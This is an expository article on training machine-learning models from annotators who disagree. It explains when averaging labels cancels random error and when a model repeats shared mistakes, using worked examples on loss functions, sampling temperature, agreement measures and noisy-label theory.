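# Learning from annotators who disagree: when a model's average answer removes error and when it repeats the majority's mistakes

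## Annotators, labels and reference standards

In supervised machine learning, developers fit a model to examples that already have an answer, called a label. A photograph may be labelled with the name of the object in it, a product review as positive or negative, and a scan with a diagnosis. Most labels come from people, called annotators (or coders, raters or graders), who often disagree, even on material that looks simple. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of labelling parts of speech, where one annotator takes "stone" in "stone lion" for a noun and another for an adjective.

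A model that learns from many annotators tends to give the answer most of them would give, or their average answer. This can make it more accurate than any one of them, because averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it keeps the mistakes that most of them make. Which effect is larger depends on the task, how the labels are combined, and what counts as a right answer.

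### From annotator to score

The simplest way to label a dataset is to ask one expert. That works for small collections, but any bias the expert has enters the data. Projects with more money hire several experts, collect two or three labels per item, and settle disagreements to produce one "gold" label for each. Very large projects mostly use crowdsourcing, where they pay many non-experts small sums or present the task as a game, and get labels faster and for much less money. The people whose labels a project collects are its annotator pool.

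The simplest rule for merging an item's labels is to keep the majority label, which is the one most annotators chose or, where there are more than two options, the most frequent one. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) question this practice in *How many labelers do you have?* because the published file usually has only one label per item and doesn't record where annotators disagreed. CIFAR and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers have long used to test computer vision, both come in that form.

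Developers train the model on some items, adjusting it until its outputs are close to the labels. They score it on other items by counting how often its answer matches the label. These scoring labels are the reference standard, and they usually come from the same process as the training labels and contain the same kinds of mistakes.

Reference labels can contain many mistakes, and estimates of the error rate depend on who checks them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts errors slightly differently using the same new annotations and gets 11.1%, but an older relabelling by other people gives 15.7%. The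 two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

A model can score very well against labels like these. RVL-CDIP is the usual benchmark for sorting scanned pages into types such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven student volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages over about two years, and counted roughly 10.5% of the labels as errors. The best reported model scores 98.8%. Even if all its misses fell on mislabelled pages, it would still repeat a label that the auditors count as an error on about 9% of pages. Some of this may be memorisation, since 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. But the errors also follow a pattern, which a model can learn like any other rule. Of the "letters" for which the auditors found a better label, 83.9% were memos, although the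 auditors describe the boundary between the two as often unclear.

### Random error and shared error

Random error varies between annotators, or from day to day for the same annotator, and nothing about the item predicts it. Shared error is error that most annotators make on the same kind of item. Researchers who study human judgment call these noise and bias. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as random variability in judgments of the same or a very similar case, and bias as systematic error in one direction.

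Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the same idea as a measurement model of the kind that survey researchers use:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other three terms are error. The occasion term $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers temporary lapses. For example, someone may accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but mark the claim false on another pass because they are tired or distracted. The annotator term $\rho_i$ covers stable habits and gaps in knowledge. For example, someone without medical training may twice reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The item term $\beta_j$ covers whatever makes the item misleading or unclear.

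Only $\beta_j$ is the same for every annotator, so averaging over a larger pool leaves it unchanged. The larger pool does shrink the other two terms, provided that people's habits bias them in different directions. If everyone in the pool lacks the same piece of knowledge, $\rho_i$ shifts all their answers in the same direction and becomes shared error too.

An ImageNet photograph originally labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder. The two species evolved to look almost the same, and non-experts can hardly tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Asking ten more non-experts would probably not have helped, since majority voting, as the researchers put it, reduces random errors but does not fix systematic ones.

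### What counts as the right answer

A label can be called an error only by comparison with a target. That target can be the majority label or the result of expert adjudication, in which experts label independently and then discuss each disagreement until they settle on one label. It can also be an outcome label, which comes from a later event or a measurement rather than from anyone's judgment, or the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label.

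Diabetes can cause macular edema, a thickening at the centre of the retina that can destroy sight. A flat photograph of the back of the eye does not show thickness directly, so screeners look for hard exudates, small deposits that often come with the swelling. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade such photographs. Their protocol counted exudates within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). Some of the specialists had been counting them out to two disc diameters, and this came to light only during adjudication.

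Suppose that a photograph shows exudates at one and a half disc diameters, and that two of the three specialists use the wider rule. The majority label is "edema". After discussion, the specialists apply the protocol, and the adjudicated label is "no edema". An optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina, then shows that the centre is 270 micrometres thick. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, set the cut-off at 250 micrometres, so the outcome label is "edema". The majority label was correct, although the reason for it was poor, and discussion replaced it with an incorrect one.

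That patient is invented, but both gaps appear in real data. For diabetic retinopathy, the damage to the retina that diabetes causes, Krause and colleagues found that the specialists' majority vote caught 88.1% of the cases that adjudication graded moderate or worse, while the other 11.9% emerged only in discussion. The gap between photograph and scan is wider. The three retina specialists whom Varadarajan and colleagues tested recognised 82–85% of the eyes that had edema on the scan, but correctly cleared only 45–50% of the eyes that did not. Exudates are a weak proxy for edema. In one earlier study that the researchers cite, only 42% of patients with hard exudates had edema on OCT. More discussion among people who all rely on exudates would not close that gap. The scan result also depends on human choices, since someone placed the measuring calipers by hand and someone chose the 250-micrometre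 threshold.

Many reference standards mix these targets. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases and physicians' consensus decides the benign ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) uses biopsy results where available and senior physicians' review elsewhere. A single accuracy figure on such a test averages agreement with biopsies and agreement with physicians. Procedures for settling disagreements vary too. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), three specialists labelled each eye photograph independently, then reviewed disputed cases after seeing one another's labels. A senior ophthalmologist decided any that remained unresolved.

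Sometimes more than one label is acceptable. Uma and colleagues show a street scene from the image collection LabelMe for which every annotator chose "inside city" although the gold label is "street", and both seem acceptable. In such cases, the distribution of labels can preserve information that a single merged label loses. CIFAR-10H, for example, records about 50 human votes for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and developers can train on the vote shares, called soft labels. For most of these images, the choice of target hardly affects the top answer, since by Guo's count the most common vote differs from the official label on just 0.8% of them.

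### Measuring agreement

Few projects can check their labels against an outcome, so most report how well the annotators agree. The raw percentage of matching labels overstates this, because people who label at random also agree sometimes. Agreement coefficients correct for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that the annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

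In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One coder uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other uses it 40%, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of the items by chance. Cohen's kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Raw agreement is even more misleading when one category dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements, two coders who guess at those rates agree 90.5% of the time, so a raw agreement of 90% is below chance.

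Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists the main alternatives. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Weighted kappa counts labels that are close on an ordered scale as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, and it can be used with missing labels and several kinds of scale.

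Many researchers in computational linguistics treat an agreement score of 0.8 between annotators as the mark of good data. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the number to a remark Klaus Krippendorff made in 1980 about a different use of labels, the study of correlations. His remark also required that the disagreement be random. Reidsma and Carletta then built an artificial dataset in which they knew every true label, corrupted the labels to simulate a coder's mistakes, and trained a neural network on the result. When the mistakes were random, the network was more accurate against the true labels than its test score suggested. When the simulated coder overused one label, the test score could be too high, even at a kappa above 0.8 if the inputs predicted the true label only weakly.

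Agreement is evidence of consistency. If annotators disagree, some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the material, so low agreement is at least a warning. High agreement is much harder to interpret. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". In an example from education by Thomas and colleagues, annotators who define student engagement as raising a hand can agree very well and still miss every student who is quietly absorbed in the lesson.

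### A thousand cases

A made-up dataset has 1,000 yes/no cases, each with a definite right answer. On 800 ordinary cases, each annotator is independently right with probability 0.8. On the other 200, which are deceptive like the sidewinder, each annotator is right with probability only 0.3.

One annotator labels 640 ordinary and 60 deceptive cases correctly on average, or 70% of all cases. A majority vote of five annotators is right when at least three of them are. For an ordinary case, the probability of that is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.942. For a deceptive case, replacing 0.8 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.7 gives 0.163. The last column of the table shows how often two separately recruited panels of the same size would give the same answer.

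| Annotators per case | Right on ordinary cases | Right on deceptive cases | Right on all cases | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% | 85.8% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few annotators. Past thirteen, total accuracy falls slightly, because the ordinary cases have almost no errors left to cancel, while the majority vote keeps getting more deceptive cases wrong that a smaller panel sometimes got right by luck.

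A model that reproduces the majority's answer is ten points better than a single annotator over the whole dataset. For someone whose case is among the 200, it is thirty points worse, and the merged labels don't show which cases those are. The label distribution would still include the correct answer for those cases, given by about three annotators in ten, but it wouldn't indicate that this answer was correct.

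Consistency, meanwhile, keeps improving as panels grow. Real data show the same tendency. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models that labelled texts generally agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. In the made-up dataset, if "yes" and "no" are equally common and annotators err equally often in both directions, kappa between two panels rises from 0.32 for single annotators to 0.72 for panels of five, and approaches 1 as panels grow further. Someone who tracked only kappa would see steady progress towards perfect agreement, even though 200 of the 1,000 agreed labels would be wrong.

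## What a model learns to output when annotators disagree

A model can learn the majority's answer even if nobody takes a vote on the labels. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average penalty under a loss function, a formula that penalizes the gap between the model's output and a label. When annotators give an item conflicting labels, no output matches them all, so the loss function determines which output has the lowest average penalty.

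### One review, ten ratings

Suppose ten annotators rate the product review "The perfect phone for anyone who hates making calls" from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Six read it as sarcasm and give it a 1. The other four take it at face value and give it a 5.

Many rating models output a single number $z$, and developers often train them with squared error, where the penalty for a label $y$ is $(z-y)^2$. The average penalty over the ten annotators is

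$$0.6(z-1)^2 + 0.4(z-5)^2$$

Its slope is $1.2(z-1) + 0.8(z-5) = 2z - 5.2$, which is zero at $z = 2.6$. This is the mean of the ten ratings, and the same calculation gives the mean for any set of labels. A rating of 2.6 suggests a lukewarm review, but none of the ten annotators read it that way.

With absolute error, the penalty is the distance $|z-y|$. Raising the output from $z = 1$ by a small step $d$ moves it away from six labels and towards four, so the average penalty rises by $0.6d - 0.4d = 0.2d$, and 1 is the better output. In general, moving the output lowers the average penalty as long as more labels lie ahead than behind, so the best output is the median. Changing a few labels can shift the median a lot. If two of the six annotators who chose 1 changed their rating to 5, the mean would go from 2.6 to 3.4, but the median would go from 1 to 5.

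Classifiers and language models output a probability for each option instead of one number. Developers usually train them with cross-entropy, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's label. If the model gives probability $q$ to a rating of 1 and the rest to 5, the average penalty is

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

The slope, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.6$, so the best output is the label distribution. An overconfident model that gave 99% to "very negative" would have an average penalty of 1.85 instead of 0.67, because each of the four dissenting labels would incur a penalty of 4.6.

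The same holds for any number of options. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it, then

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the standard example. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that squared error also has this property when the labels are yes or no. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is the share of annotators who said yes.

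Choosing the most probable rating from the learned distribution gives 1, the majority label. The table compares three possible answers to the review.

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Annotators who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 1.60 | 60% |
| 2.6 | 3.84 | 1.92 | 0% |
| 5 | 9.60 | 2.40 | 40% |

A model trained to minimize one error measure can score badly on another. Gneiting (2009) demonstrated this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulated asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and always forecast its true mean, while another forecast 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96). The prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. When the informed forecaster switched to the median, which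 is the best forecast for absolute error, its absolute error fell to 0.86.

When labels are spread symmetrically, their mean and median coincide, so the choice between squared and absolute error matters much less. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) compared five loss functions for removing noise from photographs. Networks trained on artificial noise improved real photographs by only 0.8 to 3.7 decibels, while those trained on real noise improved them by 9.4 to 11.0 decibels, whichever loss they used.

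For other kinds of damage, the result depends on the choice of loss. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained networks to repair damaged images, using other damaged copies as the targets. When random text covered part of each image, squared error pulled the result towards the average colour of the text, a medium grey. Absolute error recovered the picture because most copies of a pixel still had its true colour. When random colours replaced more than half the pixels, absolute error also pulled the result towards grey, and the researchers needed a loss that approximately finds the most common value. That loss worked even with 90% of pixels replaced, because the wrong colours varied and the true colour was still the most common. When many annotators make the same mistake, their wrong labels agree, so choosing the most common label does not protect against it.

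### Temperature

A language model that rates the review computes a probability for each digit and then draws one at random. Sampling temperature is a setting that changes these probabilities before the draw. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, give the usual formula: divide the log-probabilities by the temperature $T$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$:

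$$q_k^{(T)} = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model that has learned the label distribution rates the review 5 in 40% of runs. At 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, and the share of fives falls to 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. At 0.2 it is about 12%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable digit, so the model never answers 5. Someone who runs the model once at temperature zero sees only "very negative" and can't tell that four people in ten disagreed, although the disagreement remains in the model's probabilities.

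Temperature also affects accuracy. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained on several experts with cross-entropy learns, in the ideal case, the average of their distributions. If it samples at temperature 1, its expected score is therefore the average of theirs and cannot beat the best expert's. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote and can score higher than every expert. The researchers use this to explain how chess models can outplay the people whose games they were trained on.

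A model that had learned the label distributions exactly for the thousand made-up cases from the previous section would be as accurate at temperature 1 as a single annotator, and as accurate at temperature 0 as the majority of a very large panel. At temperature 0.5, it would be right on about 78% of all cases but only about 16% of the deceptive ones.

Users of many recent models cannot make this choice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that any non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Moonshot's Kimi documentation lists the temperature of kimi-k2.6 as fixed. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported. Users can still ask the same question many times and take the most common answer, but this is a slow substitute for temperature zero. If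 a model gives an answer in 60% of runs, that answer is the majority in a set of eleven runs only about 75% of the time.

Another way to keep the spread is to read the model's probabilities, where the provider exposes them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models score pairs of chatbot answers and compared the scores with people's preferences. The mean of the score distribution was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most probable scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and the mean favoured the right answer in 72% of those. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scoring from the whole distribution usually works better. Nobody had trained these models on the vote shares for those answers, so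 the results show that the probabilities contain useful information, but not that they match human disagreement.

Users can also ask the model to state what share of annotators would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared these stated shares with the label frequencies in ten sampled answers. On items where people disagreed strongly, the stated share was closer to the human one in 98% of matched comparisons. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. The prompts explain some of this, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. Given that prompt, a perfect model would answer 1 all ten times for the phone review and show no disagreement.

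### Averaging over items that look alike

Few datasets have ten labels per item. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, trained models on three datasets that averaged about 2.5, 5 and 51 labels per item. In the two datasets with the fewest labels per item, no annotator chose the reference label on 11% of items, so the vote shares give that label a target probability of zero.

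A model's output for an item can be more accurate than the votes on that item because the model also learns from other items. The total cross-entropy penalty for the phone review is $-6\log q - 4\log(1-q)$. Ten different reviews with one label each, six of them a 1 and four a 5, produce the same total if the model gives all ten the same output. So if the model treats ten reviews as alike, one label on each has the same effect on training as ten labels on one review.

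Lehtinen and colleagues write this as a separate averaging problem for every input $x$. In theory, a network trained with squared error outputs the mean of all the targets that could occur with $x$. Errors in the targets therefore do no lasting harm if they average to zero for each input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y} \mid x] = y$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target with its error, $y$ is the true value, and the left side is the average target for inputs that look like $x$. With limited data some error remains, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. In one of their tests, they added new random noise to every target photograph. The network could not predict the noise from its input, so it learned to output the average, which is a clean picture. Its results scored 31.61 decibels for closeness to the clean originals, compared with 31.63 for a network trained on clean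 targets.

The same researchers tested different ways to use 2,000 noisy captures. The traditional plan covered 100 scenes with 20 captures each, and merged 19 captures of each scene into one clean target. Using every pair of captures from those scenes improved results by several tenths of a decibel. Covering 1,000 scenes with only two captures each improved them by several tenths more. If labels behave like this noise, a project with money for 2,000 labels may do better to label more items than to collect more votes on each. But the noise in that test was purely random, and annotators' errors often are not.

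Suppose some annotators skim, and the word "perfect" leads them to give sarcastic reviews a 5. Across all reviews, their mistakes might cancel against other people's, but among sarcastic reviews that contain "perfect" they all go in the same direction. The average label for those reviews is too high, so the equation above does not hold for them, and a model that recognises such reviews learns the inflated rating. If the skimmers made mistakes on random reviews instead, the text would not predict the mistakes, and averaging would remove most of them.

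Models differ in which examples they treat as alike. In chess, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so training data rarely includes two players' moves from the same position. Zhang and colleagues mapped their model's internal representations and found that they reflected which side was winning, which they take as a sign that the model can apply what it learned from one position to another. The map doesn't show which positions the model averages together, and positions grouped on it could call for different moves.

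### Memorised labels, limited capacity and little data

A model that can tell every training item apart can fit each label exactly instead of averaging. If it can distinguish the ten similar reviews with one label each by some irrelevant detail, such as a typo, it can output 1 with certainty for six of them and 5 with certainty for the other four. Its average penalty then drops from 0.67 to zero, so training favours memorising the labels, including the mistaken ones.

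On a new review, such a model may follow whichever training review is most similar. If it does, it outputs a confident 5 in about four cases out of ten. It is again imitating a single annotator, and temperature zero no longer helps because each output is already close to certain. Developers usually guard against this by stopping training when the penalty on held-out items starts to rise. That check fails if copies of training items are among the held-out items, as with the duplicate pages in RVL-CDIP, because a memorised wrong label then counts as correct.

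Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers output poorly calibrated probabilities. Developers trained those models to fit small datasets exactly, so a lower penalty on the training images was weak evidence of a lower penalty on new ones. Newer models learn from datasets so large that their penalties on training data and new data are nearly the same.

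A model can also be too simple to learn the label distribution. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, $x$, and two classes. Every label is "no" when $x$ is below −1 and "yes" when it is above 1, and the labels split evenly in between. Logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy puts the probability of "yes" at about 19% at −1, rising to about 81% at 1, when it should stay at 50% between them. Just below 1, the model's output would indicate strong agreement where annotators were evenly divided, and more data would not fix this.

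Even a flexible model needs enough items to learn from. Uma and colleagues trained an image classifier on about 7,000 pictures from CIFAR-10H. Training on the vote shares instead of the majority label cut the cross-entropy between the model's outputs and people's votes on new pictures from 2.63 to 1.11. But the model chose the official label for only 67% of the new pictures, compared with 95% for the average annotator. The many votes per picture made the targets precise, but there were too few pictures.

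The way developers turn votes into probabilities can also distort the target. Uma and colleagues tried a formula that gives option $k$ a weight of $e^{n_k}$, where $n_k$ is its number of votes. This gives every option some probability, which helped on the two sparse datasets. It also exaggerates leads, so the phone review's six and four votes would become about 87% and 12%. For one CIFAR-10H picture with 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse, the formula would give dog more than 99.999%, although the official label is deer. The researchers used plain vote shares for that dataset.

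Later training can also replace the label distribution with a different target. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching a single checkable answer. If the phone review's labels served as the answers, a model that outputs 1 with probability $q$ would earn an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, when the model always outputs the majority label.

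Ni and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which had this kind of training for reasoning, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items where people disagreed strongly, the reasoning models' stated shares were closer to the human ones in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Their training had mostly used mathematics and code, so the tendency to settle on one answer seems to have carried over to tasks without a single right answer. The researchers also read 40 items on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning models' answers relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

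## How random annotator errors cancel in training

A model can learn the right answers from labels that are mostly wrong. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Who Said What* with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their paper is mainly about how doctors grade photographs of the retina, but they began by testing the common intuition that a model can't be more accurate than the labels it learns from.

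They changed some of the labels at random to one of the other nine digits, trained a small neural network on 50,000 of the images, and tested it against the true labels of 10,000 new ones. With correct training labels, the network got 1.01% of the test images wrong. Its error rose to only 2.29% when half the training labels were wrong, and to 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

The network could do this because the true digit was still the most common label. At 80% corruption, 20% of images of a 3 keep the label "3". The wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, so each gets about 8.9%. A network that learns these shares for images that look like a 3 and then picks the largest will output 3.

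The researchers corrupted the labels once, before training, so a mislabeled image kept the same wrong label throughout. The errors could therefore cancel only across different images of the same digit. If the test labels had contained the same errors, a perfect network would have scored only 20%.

At 90% corruption, every digit would get 10% of the labels, leaving nothing to learn. The error rate rose sharply only when the labels were extremely unreliable.

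### What a noisy label is worth

Wrong labels still have a cost, because the network needs many more of them. Guan and colleagues estimated how many using mutual information, a measure of how much a label reduces uncertainty about the truth. With ten equally common digits, a correct label provides ln 10, or about 2.3 units (called nats). A label that is right 20% of the time provides

$$\ln 10 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{9} \approx 0.044$$

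By this measure, 60,000 such labels should be worth about 1,148 clean ones (60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3). The researchers needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results, so the estimate was close. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each level of corruption.

| Wrong labels | Share of true digit | Share of each wrong digit | Test error | Noisy labels per clean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
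| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.01% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 2.29% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 8.23% | 52 |

So if a careful label costs ten times as much as a careless one, careless labels are better value when half of them are wrong, but not when 80% are.

This exchange rate holds only for random errors. Suppose an annotator labels every digit as the next one up, so that each 3 becomes a 4. These labels have the full 2.3 nats of mutual information with the true digits, since anyone who knew about the shift could undo it, but a network trained on them would get every image wrong.

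### The condition for errors to cancel

Annotator errors cancel out in training if, for each kind of item, annotators choose the true label more often than any other label. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls such errors "class-preserving" and proves that this is the weakest condition under which the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Annotators who are right only 40% of the time can therefore still produce a perfect model if their mistakes are spread over many options. But if the other 60% of their labels all name the same wrong option, the model learns that option.

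Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measured how comfortably the condition holds. For items that look like $x$, let $p_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $\tilde{p}_k$ its share of the noisy labels. Their relative signal strength is

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde{p}_i - \tilde{p}_j}{\max_i p_i - p_j}$$

The numerator is the lead of the most frequent noisy label over class $j$, and the denominator is the true lead of the most probable class over class $j$. When both leads are zero, the ratio counts as infinite. If every item that looks like $x$ belongs to one class, the signal strength is that class's lead over the runner-up among the noisy labels, or zero if a wrong label is the most frequent. For the digits, the signal strength is 0.44 at 50% corruption and 0.11 at 80%.

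The researchers then considered the simplest possible method, which is to train on the noisy labels as if they were correct. Suppose that the signal strength is above $\kappa$ for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of items. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the extra error from training on noisy labels is at most about

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $V$ measures how complicated the model is. More labels shrink the second term. Keeping it constant as $\kappa$ falls takes $1/\kappa^2$ times as many labels, which is about 5 times for the half-corrupted digits and 81 times for the digits with 80% wrong labels. These are close to the 4.5 and 52 in the table, although one calculation is a worst-case bound and the other an estimate from information theory.

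Collecting more labels does not shrink $\varepsilon$. In the thousand made-up cases from the first section, true labels lead by 0.6 on the ordinary cases and trail on the 200 deceptive ones, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model can stay wrong on 20% of cases. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no other method does much better in the worst case without further assumptions. With two classes, a learner could halve the loss by ignoring the misleading labels and guessing, but the noisy labels don't show which ones are misleading.

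Ignoring the noise also works well on real labels. The same researchers did this when they trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a network that had learned from images without labels. They got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a set of CIFAR images labelled by crowd workers. It probably helped that a linear classifier on fixed features has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes, and that people who label CIFAR images rarely agree on a wrong answer.

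A pool of annotators can satisfy the condition even if some of its members don't. On a yes/no task, two annotators who are right 80% of the time and one who is right 30% of the time are right 63% of the time on average, so a model trained on all their labels learns the correct answers. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) uses a closely related condition on the pool's average to recover each annotator's error rates. The method assumes that mistakes depend only on an item's true class, so a smudged 3 is as likely to be mislabeled as a clear one.

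### Chess players who beat their teachers

In the digit experiment, the researchers made the errors random themselves. The chess study by Zhang and colleagues tested whether people's own mistakes cancel in the same way. They used about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned to predict the next characters in a game's written record. It was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

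The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature close to zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

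A model can choose a good move that none of its teachers usually plays. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one plays a move that loses a knight and the other plays a move that loses a rook. A model that learns their average gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each blunder, so at temperature zero it plays the best move every time.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning for the model trained on players rated up to 1000 from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was over five percentage points. The researchers suggest that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake at an important moment.

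The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to too little variety in its training games. Random mistakes may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't account for the difference between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 2000 may have knowledge that hardly anyone at 1500 has, in which case averaging the play of 1500-rated players would not supply it.

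As evidence, the researchers measured how much players' choices varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. This is weak support because such positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and there were only three datasets to compare. The explanation also depends on better players making the same mistakes, but their choices may vary less because they agree on good moves. Another possible explanation is that a small model playing without a board reaches its own limit near a rating of 1500, where the other two models also stopped.

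In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of variety more directly, using simulated experts whose mistakes they controlled. They gave each expert its own flawed copy of a network of facts about invented people and places, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on millions of short texts based on these copies. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

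The number of experts mattered because each one had fixed beliefs. An expert who believes something false repeats it in every text, so more text from the same expert doesn't cancel the mistake. If each expert has a 20% chance of being right about a given fact, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five experts in a group are wrong about it. In a group of 100, about 20 are right, and the others' errors are spread across different wrong answers. For a labelling project, this suggests that a thousand labels are safer coming from fifty people than from two.

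Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so they also studied the case where people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers a legal question correctly 90% of the time, while nine other people each answer correctly 20% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. If all ten write equally often, only 27% of the answers are correct, and the model learns the misconception. If the lawyer writes 70% of the answers, 69% are correct. In the simulations, models also became accurate when there were enough experts and those experts wrote mostly about their own subjects. The earlier proof that a model at temperature 1 can't do better than the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

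Sending legal questions to lawyers changes which answer is most frequent, even if nobody weights the votes afterwards. Many labelling projects lose this advantage because they assign items to annotators at random.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

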